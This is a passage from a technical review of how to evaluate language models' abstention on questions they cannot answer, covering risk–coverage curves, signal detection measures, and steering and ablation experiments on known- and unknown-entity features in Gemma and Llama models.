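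The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four frontier models from different companies. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system abstained. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its net score (accuracy minus hallucination rate) rose from 5 to 28 points, which implies that errors fell from about 44% to 14% of all questions. The other three models also had lower accuracy and a higher net score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the method for all four models.

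Their preferred fix is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. With the rubric in the prompt, the mitigation beat the baseline for all four models at every penalty they tested, including zero. The result at zero is less striking than it sounds, because there the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unmitigated models scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

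This evidence shows convincingly that accuracy is a bad way to select models that should admit ignorance. It is weaker evidence about how much current hallucination comes from such selection, because the experiments compare scores and do not trace how developers trained their models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so performance under an open rubric may differ from performance in ordinary use. Steering experiments can still use the penalties without a stated threshold, because researchers can compute the score at several values of $t$ from the same counts.

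### The risk–coverage curve

Researchers can show the whole range of trade-offs instead of choosing one. They give each answer a confidence value, such as the probability the model assigned to it or the extent to which repeated samples agree, and withhold answers that fall below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and it also raises risk if more confident answers are more often correct. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

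Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this approach to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), setting a threshold to keep the error rate below a chosen target while answering as many cases as possible. They are often cited for the curve, but *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that one can instead fix a minimum coverage and minimise risk. This choice affects which of the three policies is best, since only C meets a 5% risk limit, but B is best if the model must answer at least 70% of the questions.

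On the plot, policy B is at 70% coverage and 22.9% risk, and policy C is at 5% coverage and 2% risk. Both could lie on the same curve, because the 50 answers that C gives could be the 50 most confident of the 700 that B gives. The two policies would then separate known from unknown questions equally well and differ only in their threshold, yet every score in the second table ranks one above the other. Policy A lies on a different curve, a flat line at 40% risk, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the risk at any coverage.

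The area under the curve condenses it into one number, for which lower is better:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

where $r(c)$ is the risk at coverage $c$. For the example model, random withholding gives an area of 0.40. A perfect confidence measure would rank all 600 right answers above all 400 wrong ones, so risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then rise as $(c - 0.6)/c$. The area would be $0.4 + 0.6\ln 0.6 \approx 0.094$. It can't reach zero, because at full coverage the model still gives all its wrong answers.

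The area under the risk–coverage curve depends on how much the model knows as well as how well it abstains. A model with 80% accuracy and useless confidence values has an area of 0.20, and a model with 60% accuracy can only match that if its confidence values are fairly good. The area also weights all levels of coverage equally, even the lowest, where risk depends on a handful of answers and few applications would operate. Two methods whose curves cross can have the same area, even though one is better for a cautious medical assistant and the other for a trivia app.

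A steering experiment with one vector at one strength produces a single point, which isn't enough to calculate the area under a curve. Repeating it with several values of $\alpha$ gives more points, but they may not match what moving a threshold along one ranking would produce, because each strength can also change the answers. Zhang and colleagues have the same problem with models trained to abstain. They solve it by adjusting the confidence-threshold method until it answers the same share of questions as the trained model (matched coverage), then comparing the risks.

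## What separates knowledge-sensitivity from a uniform shift toward refusing?

If steering raises both a model's abstention rate and its selective accuracy, researchers have to rule out two simpler explanations, or null hypotheses, before they can conclude that the model has become better at telling which questions to decline.

Under random withholding, the edit makes the model decline a fixed share of the questions it would otherwise have answered, whether or not it knows the answers. Selective accuracy stays flat and the newly withheld answers are wrong no more often than the model's answers were before the edit, as with policy A earlier.

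A threshold shift is harder to rule out. Suppose the model already has some internal evidence about which questions are unknown and abstains when this evidence passes a cut-off. An edit that lowers the cut-off will make it also abstain on questions whose evidence fell just below the old one. If the evidence is informative, the model would have answered those questions wrong more often than average, so selective accuracy rises. But the edit has only moved the model along its existing trade-off curve, without changing how the evidence ranks the questions.

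A rise in selective accuracy is therefore enough to reject random withholding, provided that steering hasn't changed the answers. To reject a threshold shift, researchers need to measure the quality of the evidence separately from the cut-off.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity to what a model knows from a uniform shift toward refusing. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where a listener who says "yes" more readily catches more of the tones but also reports more that weren't there. Applied to abstention, the theory assumes that each question produces some evidence that its answer is unknown. The evidence levels for known and unknown questions form two overlapping bell curves, with unknown questions higher on average, and the model abstains when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

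Let $H$ be the correct-abstention rate and $F$ the over-abstention rate. If the two bell curves are equally wide, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(2\%)$ is about −2. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero if the model abstains equally often on known and unknown questions. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a lower $c$ means the model abstains more readily.

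Che and Li used steering to raise Gemma 2 2B's abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%, but they tested only unknown entities, so there is no matching value of $F$. Suppose, hypothetically, that $F$ was 2% before steering. Then $d'$ was $-0.44 + 2.05$, or about 1.6. If steering only moved the threshold, $d'$ would stay the same, so $z(F)$ would be $0.81 - 1.61 = -0.80$ and $F$ would be about 21%. The gap between $H$ and $F$ would grow from 31 points to 58 with no change in sensitivity.

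The gap grows because most of the questions under each bell curve lie near its middle. A threshold that starts far to the right of both curves and moves left therefore passes most of the unknown questions before it reaches most of the known ones.

Other values of $F$ after steering would have different implications. The selective accuracies below assume 600 known and 400 unknown questions, and an edit that withholds some answers but leaves the rest unchanged.

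| | $H$ | $F$ | Gap | $d'$ | $c$ | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 33% | 2% | 31 points | 1.61 | 1.25 | 69% |
| After: better sensitivity | 79% | 5% | 74 points | 2.45 | 0.42 | 87% |
| After: threshold shift | 79% | 21% | 58 points | 1.61 | 0.00 | 85% |
| After: worse sensitivity | 79% | 40% | 39 points | 1.06 | −0.28 | 81% |
| After: random withholding | 79% | 69% | 10 points | 0.30 | −0.66 | 69% |

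When $F$ rises to 40%, the model gets worse at separating known from unknown questions, yet both the gap and the selective accuracy go up. In this example, a threshold shift and a real improvement differ by only two points of selective accuracy, which an experiment with a few hundred questions could easily miss.

The prediction of 21% also depends heavily on the starting value of $F$, which is hard to measure when it's small. If a model abstains on 2 of 100 known questions, the 95% interval for $F$ runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Under a pure threshold shift, $F$ after steering could then be anywhere from about 10% to 41%. Researchers therefore need to test many more known questions than they might guess from the low baseline. If the model never abstains on known questions, $z(F)$ is infinite, and researchers usually add half an abstention to the counts to keep it finite.

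The hypothetical 2% may also make the model look better than it is. In a separate sample of 148 matched pairs, Che and Li found that the unedited model abstained on 86 of the unknown questions and 45 of the known ones, which gives a $d'$ of only about 0.7. At that $d'$, a threshold shift that raised $H$ to 79% would raise $F$ to about 54%. Their labels apply to entities rather than individual facts, so the model may not have known the answers to some of the 45 questions.

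Both kinds of change occur in practice. *AgentAbstain* applies these formulas to models that carry out tasks, and compares successive releases from the same developer. Between two DeepSeek models, $d'$ barely moved, from 1.27 to 1.32, while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, $d'$ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and $c$ rose from 0.13 to 0.47. These values imply that the correct-abstention rate fell in both families, from about 56% to 46% for DeepSeek and from about 71% to 66% for GPT. GPT-5.5 had become better at telling the tasks apart and less inclined to abstain, but the correct-abstention rate alone would suggest that both newer models had become worse at abstaining.

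### When the two curves have different widths

The formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence varies equally within known and unknown questions, which need not be true. For example, the evidence might vary more among unknown questions because they include both obvious inventions and half-familiar names. In that case, moving the threshold changes $d'$ even though the evidence is the same.

A plot of $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ reveals the problem. As the threshold moves, the points trace a straight line whose slope $s$ is the width of the known curve divided by the width of the unknown one. Only a slope of 1 keeps $d'$ constant. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to factual question answering, uses this slope to check for unequal widths. It also describes a corrected measure of sensitivity:

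$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr]$$

which stays constant along the line. (The 2026 paper prints $s$ in front of $z(H)$ instead, but that version would change as the threshold moved.)

The worked example depends heavily on the slope. If $s$ is 0.7, a pure threshold shift from 33% to 79% raises $F$ to about 39%, and $d'$ falls to 1.1. The "worse sensitivity" row in the table might therefore reflect only a threshold shift. If $s$ is 1.42, the same shift raises $F$ only to about 12%, and $d'$ rises to 2.0, which looks like an improvement.

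The slope of 1.42 was measured on a different kind of decision. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell when an action, such as calling a tool, is warranted. They steered Qwen3-8B toward acting and then trained an unsteered copy to imitate it. On QuestBench, which tests whether a model has enough information to solve a problem, the copy's criterion moved 1.97 toward acting and its $d'$ rose by 0.72. Shifting the criterion by 1.97 along a line of slope 1.42 would raise $d'$ by about 0.68, so nearly all of the apparent gain is an artefact of unequal widths.

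Dong and colleagues confirmed this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model should act gets a higher score than one where it shouldn't. They computed the AUC from the model's answer probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUC changed by less than 0.02.

Researchers can look for the same problem in an abstention experiment by steering at several strengths and plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ for each one. A threshold shift with equal widths would produce points along a line of slope 1. Any other pattern is ambiguous, since the widths might differ or the sensitivity might change as the steering gets stronger. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need the unsteered model's curve, which they can trace by varying a cut-off on the probability it gives to abstaining. If the steered points fall on that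 curve, steering has only moved the threshold, whatever the slope. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same two formulas for refusals of unsafe requests, but it draws its curves with a single parameter, which assumes a slope of 1 and so can't test for it.

Even a change that should affect only the criterion rarely leaves $d'$ exactly the same. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI after a prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of them were. The stated share doesn't help a model tell which texts are AI-written, so it should affect only the criterion. It moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction, but it also changed $d'$ by 0.14 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. In 28 of the comparisons, the statistical interval for the change in $d'$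 excluded zero. A rise of 0.1 or 0.2 in $d'$ in a steering paper is therefore weak evidence that steering made refusals more sensitive to what the model knows, even if the rise is statistically significant.

### Why a fixed vector can't pick out the unknown questions

Steering adds the same vector $\alpha d$ to every prompt, so the vector carries no information about which questions are unknown. Any selectivity in the steered model must come from what the model already computes about each question.

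This doesn't mean that steering can never improve sensitivity. Let $m(q)$ be the margin by which the model favours abstaining over answering question $q$, measured in the raw scores (logits) that it turns into probabilities. For a small edit,

$$m_\alpha(q) \approx m(q) + \alpha\, g(q)$$

where $g(q)$ is how strongly the margin for that question responds to movement along $d$.

If $g$ is the same for every question, all the margins rise by the same amount and their order stays the same. This is a pure threshold shift, whether or not the margins are normally distributed. If $g$ is larger for unknown questions than for known ones, steering makes the model more selective. That could happen if the middle layers distinguish known from unknown questions quite well but the later layers make little use of the distinction. If $g$ varies with something unrelated to knowledge, such as the question's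 length or topic, steering adds noise and makes the model less selective.

These effects can be combined in one formula. Suppose that the margins have averages $\mu_U$ and $\mu_K$ for unknown and known questions and a spread of $\sigma$ within each group. Let $g$ have averages $\gamma_U$ and $\gamma_K$ and a spread of $\tau$, independent of the original margins. Then

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{\mu_U - \mu_K + \alpha\,(\gamma_U - \gamma_K)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \alpha^2\tau^2}}$$

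If $\gamma_U = \gamma_K$, sensitivity cannot rise as $\alpha$ grows. As the steering becomes very strong, $d'$ approaches $(\gamma_U - \gamma_K)/\tau$, which does not depend on the model's original sensitivity. The approximation is least reliable for edits that large, so this limit is more a reason to be suspicious of strong steering than a prediction of its effect.

The rescaling between layers is another reason for suspicion. In most current transformers, each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it. Adding a perpendicular vector twice as long as the stream makes the total about 2.2 times as long, so rescaling shrinks the original contents to about 45% of their former size. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, steering left the projections for LeBron James and Wilson Brown 4 units apart, and rescaling would reduce that difference to about 1.8 in the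 next layer. The published steering of Gemma 2 2B used vectors of roughly this relative length.

Matched pairs of questions offer a direct way to distinguish knowledge-sensitivity from a uniform shift. Dong and colleagues paired questions that mention the same tool but have opposite correct answers, such as whether to use a hotplate on food that is very cold or very hot. For each question, they measured the margin between "Yes" and "No". The difference between the two margins in a pair indicates how well the model separates the two situations, and their sum indicates how far it leans toward "Yes" on both. A uniform shift changes the sum but not the difference. Itai and colleagues' pairs of real and fictional novels would allow the same calculation for abstention, using the margin between abstaining and answering.

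The argument applies only to a vector added for every prompt at the same strength. If a separate detector controls when the vector is added, the detector's output carries information about the question.

### What ablation should do

Ablation subtracts $(x \cdot d)\,d$, which varies by question, so unlike steering it can remove information. This makes it a useful test of a direction's role in the unedited model.

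If the direction carried the knowledge signal, ablating it should lower $d'$, with $H$ and $F$ moving toward each other. If it only set the threshold, abstention should fall on both known and unknown questions while $d'$ stays the same. Suppose $H$ is 79% and $F$ is 21% before the ablation. Rates of 50% and 40% afterwards would give a $d'$ of about 0.25, so most of the signal would be gone. Rates of 33% and 2% would leave $d'$ at 1.6. The gap between $H$ and $F$ shrinks from 58 points to 10 in the first case and to 31 in the second, so a smaller gap after ablation doesn't prove that the direction carried knowledge. Similarly, a bigger gap after steering doesn't prove that the direction added knowledge.

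Real results may be less clear, because ablation sets every projection to zero, and zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. In the example where the projections are 2 for LeBron James and 6 for Wilson Brown, ablation would make both questions look more familiar than the LeBron James question did before, so the model would lose some of its signal and also abstain less. Replacing each projection with the average over all questions would avoid most of this drop in abstention.

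A stable $d'$ after ablating a direction is also weaker evidence than a fall, because other directions may carry the same information. A fall might instead reflect general damage, so researchers should also ablate random directions and check that the model still answers ordinary questions correctly.

Calculating $d'$ requires ablating the direction on both known and unknown questions. Che and Li's removal tests, which use a related edit, cover only unknown questions.

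### Tests from weakest to strongest

Evaluations should report at least $H$ and $F$. If both rise until they are nearly equal, the edit has made the model abstain more or less at random. If $H$ rises while $F$ stays the same, and there are enough known questions to measure $F$ well, a threshold shift is an implausible explanation. Most results will fall between these cases, and interpreting them depends on the $d'$ calculated from the two rates, which relies on assumptions about how the evidence is distributed.

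Many studies also steer with a random direction of the same length. This tests whether any disturbance of that size would make the model abstain, perhaps because it disrupts the recall of facts. It doesn't measure knowledge-sensitivity, because a direction that makes a model refuse everything would also cause much more abstention than a random one.

A random-direction control is also easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything that the later layers use. Dong and colleagues found that their chosen directions changed the margin between "Yes" and "No" 8 to 40 times as much as random directions of the same length. They therefore tried eight random directions at higher strengths, aiming to match the chosen direction's effect on the margin. Four left the criterion roughly where it was, and the other four made the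 model give the same answer every time before they reached that effect. An abstention study could similarly scale each random direction until it produces the same overall abstention rate as the chosen direction, then compare which questions the model declines.

Paired transitions are more informative because they track what happens to each question. The researchers record whether the unedited model answered correctly, and then whether the steered model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. Zhang and colleagues use these counts to split the risk after an edit exactly into two parts. With $C$ for coverage (to keep it apart from the criterion) and $r_0$ for the original risk,

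$$r(C) = \frac{r_0}{C} \;-\; G_{\text{ans}} \;-\; \frac{1-C}{C}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions still answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is rejection precision. Policy B from the earlier 1,000-question example changed no answers, so the formula gives a risk of $0.571 - 0 - 0.343$, or 22.9%. If the edit had also turned 35 of the remaining right answers into wrong ones, $G_{\text{ans}}$ would be −0.05 and the risk would be 27.9%, even though the model declined the same questions.

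Transitions between answering and abstaining can also show that an edit isn't a uniform shift. When Che and Li steered Gemma 2 2B, 197 questions went from an answer to an abstention, but 13 went the other way. Those 13 reversals should not have happened if steering had raised every margin by the same amount. Random sampling doesn't explain them, because the model always chose its most probable next word, but mistakes by the judge might explain some. The pattern suggests that $g(q)$ varies between questions. It doesn't show whether the variation is related to knowledge, because all 400 questions had the same "unknown" label.

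This test requires an initial answer to every question, including those on which the unedited model abstains. Zhang and colleagues got these answers with a prompt that didn't offer "I don't know" as an option. The test also can't rule out a threshold shift, because that too withholds wrong answers more often than right ones.

Researchers can also measure how accurate the withheld answers would have been, ideally over several attempts at each question, and compare that with the accuracy of all the answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* contains the numbers needed for this comparison in an unsteered model. GPT-4o got 63.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions right when it had to choose one of four answers. When it could also abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and it abstained on the other 56.6%. If the answers it still gave were the same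 as before, about 60% of the withheld ones would have been right, which is hardly better than the 64% expected from random withholding.

Lower accuracy among the newly withheld answers would have ruled out random withholding but not a threshold shift. In the threshold-shift example, where $H$ rises from 33% to 79% and $F$ from 2% to 21%, only 38% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, compared with 69% of all answers before steering. The accuracy of withheld answers tends to rise with the amount of abstention, because the answers most likely to be wrong are withheld first. Comparing two methods this way is therefore fair only if they withhold the same number of answers.

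Sweeping the steering strength produces a curve instead of a single point. This tests the equal-variance assumption and guards against a result that depends on one lucky value of $\alpha$. Dong and colleagues swept the strength in sixteen models and, for each model, picked the value that moved the criterion furthest toward acting while $d'$ stayed within 25% of its original level. No strength qualified for one model. The stable $d'$ at the chosen strengths is partly a product of this selection rule.

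In a cleaner check on two models, they also fitted the direction and chose its strength on half of their own questions, then measured the effect on the other half. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering moved the criterion from 0.75 to 0.42 and changed $d'$ by only 0.02. This is good evidence that steering can act as an almost pure threshold shift. But these were yes-or-no questions about when to act, and steering toward abstention on factual questions may behave differently.

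The most demanding test compares the steered model with the unsteered model when both answer the same share of questions, with the unsteered model withholding the answers it is least confident in. If the steered model's error rate on the questions it answers is no lower, a developer could get the same benefit by setting a confidence cut-off on the unsteered model.

The result depends on the confidence measure. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, with abstentions in between. They averaged rejection precision over three models and three sets of factual questions:

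| How the system decides what to withhold | Average rejection precision |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the words in the answer | 59.5% |
| The model's estimate that its answer is true | 74.8% |
| Agreement in meaning among ten further answers | 84.6% |
| TruthRL's own abstentions | 84.3% |

TruthRL appears to be much better at identifying questions it can't answer than a baseline that uses word probabilities, but it has no advantage over semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers agree. If a steering method beats only the weakest of these baselines, the result may only reflect how weak that baseline is.

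Lower risk at matched coverage may also come from better answers. On TriviaQA, a TruthRL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%. At the same coverage, semantic entropy applied to the original model gave a risk of 22.1%. According to the formula above, better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points relative to this baseline, and its choice of which questions to decline raised it by 0.2 points. The matched-coverage test therefore works best alongside the paired transitions.

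An even simpler baseline is to add a constant to the score of one answer word, which moves the threshold by construction. Dong and colleagues compared this with steering on benchmarks where the model replies with a single word or letter, using fifty labelled examples to choose the strength of each method. The constant did as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases. Free-form replies may have no single word to adjust, so steering could be the more convenient way to move the threshold for them.

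A matched-coverage comparison needs a rule for unusable replies, such as broken text. Zhang and colleagues exclude a question if any method gave an unusable reply to it, which suits their purpose because most of those replies came from the untrained models. In a steering experiment, that rule would hide damage caused by the edit, so unusable replies should count against the steered model.

There may be room for improvement even after a failed matched-coverage test. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o's answer probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.90, or a $d'$ of about 1.8. Its abstentions imply a $d'$ of only about 0.3. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a simple cut-off on those probabilities would have given a selective accuracy above 90% at the same coverage, instead of 69%. The prompt had warned that some questions might have no correct option, so GPT-4o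 may have abstained partly for reasons other than low confidence. Still, when a model's abstentions depend so little on the information it has, an edit could in principle make them depend on it more.

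## What did steering the known-entity and unknown-entity features show?

Two later papers repeated parts of Ferrando and colleagues' experiments on known-entity and unknown-entity latents, one with the same model and one with a much larger model. In both, the latents still distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. There was much less support for the claim that the latents help determine which questions a model declines.

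### Choosing the latents

Ferrando and colleagues collected almost 35,000 players, films, cities and songs, and sorted them by whether Gemma 2 could recall facts about them. They then ran the model on prompts containing these names and recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. For latent $j$, let $f_j^{U}$ be the share of unknown entities on which it was active, and $f_j^{K}$ the share of known ones. The separation score for unknown entities is

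$$s_j^{U} = f_j^{U} - f_j^{K}$$

and the score for known entities reverses the subtraction. A latent that is active on every unknown name and no known one scores 1, and a latent that is equally active on both scores 0.

A latent could get a high overall score by responding only to obscure athletes. The researchers therefore calculated a separate score for each of the four entity types, and ranked each latent by its lowest score:

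$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \arg\max_j \, \min_t \, s_{j,t}^{U}$$

where $t$ is the entity type. Under this rule, a latent that scores 0.8 on players but 0.05 on songs loses to one that scores 0.4 on everything. They also dropped any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, because they wanted latents that were specific to names. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity latent was in layer 13 and the top unknown-entity latent in layer 15, out of 26 layers.

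This procedure selects latents only for detection and uses no information about when the model abstains, so a top-ranked latent might have had no effect on abstention.

To check whether the latents detect unfamiliar entities, the researchers tested them on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. This difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity latent was inactive on almost half of the titles, though the model had presumably never seen most of the songs.

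They also checked whether the latents merely respond to tokens that are hard to predict, as tokens in obscure names often are. Across a large sample of web text, the unknown-entity latent's activation had almost no correlation with how predictable the token was. The tokens that activated it tended to be less predictable than usual, but the researchers consider this effect modest. These results make it less likely that the latent merely responds to hard-to-predict tokens, but they don't rule it out.

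Ferrando and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that these findings show "that models can have self-knowledge", and in another only that the findings suggest it. The weaker wording seems right to me for detection, but detection doesn't settle whether the model uses this knowledge when it abstains.

### Steering and ablation on unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model but steered the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Without steering, the chat model abstained on some of the 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention to almost 100% for all four entity types. As a control, they steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength.

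Steering with the known-entity feature reduced abstention slightly. The steered model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the unsteered model had declined to discuss.

The researchers also ablated the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. The model then abstained much less often on unknown entities, and they concluded that the direction plays a crucial role in the chat model's refusals. Because the direction came from the base model, they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising names. Results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

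The effect of steering did not grow steadily with its strength. For Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player the model doesn't know, the researchers printed the reply at 13 values of $\alpha$. Without steering, the model said he was born in Berlin. At 200, 300 and 400 it abstained, but at 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it began to describe him as a professional soccer player. At 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name, and at 1,100 it associated him with baseball. This is only one question, but it suggests that the best strength for one question may be too much for another.

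### What happened to known entities?

The main experiment covers only unknown entities. For known entities, the evidence of refusals in Gemma 2 2B is one reply about a well-known basketball player, and in the 9B model it is one other example. These examples show that steering can make a model decline a question about someone famous, but not how often it does so.

The missing rate could be very high. In Che and Li's matched pairs, the unedited model's abstentions separated known from unknown entities with a $d'$ of only about 0.7. If steering only shifted the model's threshold for abstaining, raising abstention on unknown entities to 98% would also raise it to about 91% on known ones.

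For Llama 3.1 8B, the appendix also plots refusals on 100 questions about known entities, because the unedited model already abstained on most questions about unknown ones, which left little room for an increase. The researchers reasonably count a rise in refusals as evidence that the direction controls refusal. For a developer trying to reduce hallucinations, however, a rise on known entities is mostly a drawback. The paper shows these rates in a bar chart without giving the numbers.

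Two other experiments suggest that the unknown-entity direction affects known entities. In one, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and measured the margin between "Yes" and "No". The unedited model favored "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced the margin for known entities, making the model less inclined to answer "Yes" when that was the right answer.

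The other experiment measured how steering affects certain attention heads in the later layers. When a model recalls a fact about a person, these heads copy information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced how much they attended to the name, even for known entities. The reduction was significantly larger than with a random latent in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and in all 10 in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it was significantly larger in only 1 of 10 comparisons, but steering with the second-ranked latent raised that to 9.

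If steering interferes with recall, it may also turn some of the remaining right answers into wrong ones, and a count of refusals would not include those errors.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that separate right from wrong answers, which is closer to what good abstention requires than separating familiar from unfamiliar names. They excluded refusals from this analysis. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best latent had an AUC of 0.73 and was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. They used this latent to predict errors rather than to steer the model.

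### Steering beyond the latent's natural range

Che and Li repeated the detection and steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B, then tested whether the model uses the latents in its ordinary processing. On 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had held out, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUC of 0.75.

The published steering also worked, raising abstentions from 132 to 316 on 400 questions at $\alpha = 400$. The increase was between 42 and 52 percentage points for every entity type. The final rate of 79% is lower than the original result of almost 100%, but much of the difference comes from scoring, since scoring with the string rule gives 92%.

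Che and Li then compared the steered latent with its natural range, the values it takes on unedited prompts. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, the median value was 4.8 and the highest was 31.7. Each unit of the steering vector raises the latent's value by about 0.28, so steering with $\alpha = 400$ raises it by about 113. This brings the value for a typical question to about 118, almost four times the highest unedited value.

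To separate the effect of natural values from the effect of extreme ones, they set the latent to a chosen value at the last token of the name and left every other token alone:

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstentions on 400 questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 (37.0%) | |
| About 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 points |
| About 118, as under the published steering | 196 (49.0%) | +12 points |

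The 95% interval for the change at the natural value runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the true effect could be zero. The extreme value clearly raised abstention.

Che and Li argue that a very large edit can act through parts of the network that the latent's ordinary variation never engages. This could be true, but a proportional effect could also explain the dose experiment. The move from 4.8 to 15.5 is less than a tenth of the move from 4.8 to 118, so if abstention rose in proportion to the latent's value, the smaller move would add about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 they observed. Under either explanation, raising this latent within its natural range at this token has little effect on whether the model abstains.

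Where the edit is made also seems to matter. Setting the latent to about 118 at the name alone raised the abstention rate by 12 points, while the published steering, which also edits the closing tokens of the prompt, just before the model's reply, raised it by 46. The two experiments used different questions, but their unedited abstention rates were only 4 points apart, so most of the published effect probably depends on editing the closing tokens.

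Che and Li also tested whether edits within the natural range are always too weak to have a detectable effect, which could explain the small effects. They fitted a separate direction for refusal, using prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the projection on this direction to its average for refusals raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts (95% interval 18 to 39). An edit to a natural value can therefore have a large effect when the direction matters to the behaviour.

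The known-entity latent had almost no effect on accuracy in a related test by Che and Li. They used the 500 entities for which Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate with a common name than with a rare one. When they copied the entire residual-stream vector at the last token of the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, they recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which shows that this latent carried essentially none of the information at that token that helps the model recall the fact.

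### Installation, removal and rescue

A latent could still help a model tell known questions from unknown ones even if raising its value on unknown ones has little effect. Che and Li therefore paired each unknown entity with a known one of the same type and swapped the latent's values between the two prompts.

In the earlier made-up example, the projection on an "unknown" direction is 2 for LeBron James and 6 for Wilson Brown. Installation sets James's value to 6 to test whether the model starts to abstain, and removal sets Brown's value to 2 to test whether it stops. Unlike ordinary steering, both edits use values the model produced on a real prompt.

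Let $A(K, z_U)$ be the abstention rate on known questions when they carry the values from their unknown partners, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A(K, z_U) - A(K, z_K)}{A(U, z_U) - A(K, z_K)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{A(U, z_U) - A(U, z_K)}{A(U, z_U) - A(K, z_K)}$$

The denominator is the gap between the unedited model's abstention rates on unknown and known questions. An installation score of 1 means installing the value alone makes the model abstain on known questions as often as the unedited model does on unknown ones. A removal score of 1 means removing the value makes the model abstain on unknown questions only as often as the unedited model does on known ones.

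In the 148 Gemma pairs, the unedited model abstained on 86 unknown questions and 45 known ones, a gap of 41. Installing the unknown-entity latent's values raised abstentions on the known questions from 45 to 50, for a score of 5/41, or 0.12. Removal lowered abstentions on the unknown questions by 3, for a score of 3/41, or 0.07.

For the known-entity latent, removal means raising its value on an unknown question to the value it has on a familiar name. This lowered abstentions by 8, for a score of 0.20, the largest of the four scores for the published latents. The drop fits Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for familiar names suppresses a default refusal.

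A rescue experiment tests whether an earlier part of the network affects abstention through the feature. The researchers first edit an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature's value and the model's behaviour. Then they restore the feature's original value in a later layer while leaving the earlier edit in place. The score is the share of the behavioural change that this reverses. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, an edit at layer 12 lowered abstentions on unknown questions from 299 to 249 of 400. Restoring the feature's value at layer 15 raised them to 262, for a score of 13/50, or 0.26.

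Che and Li also ran these tests on dense (difference-of-means) directions for unknown and known entities. If a dense direction had large effects where the latents had small ones, the problem would lie with the individual latents, not with the idea that models represent familiarity.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | — |
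| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | — |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
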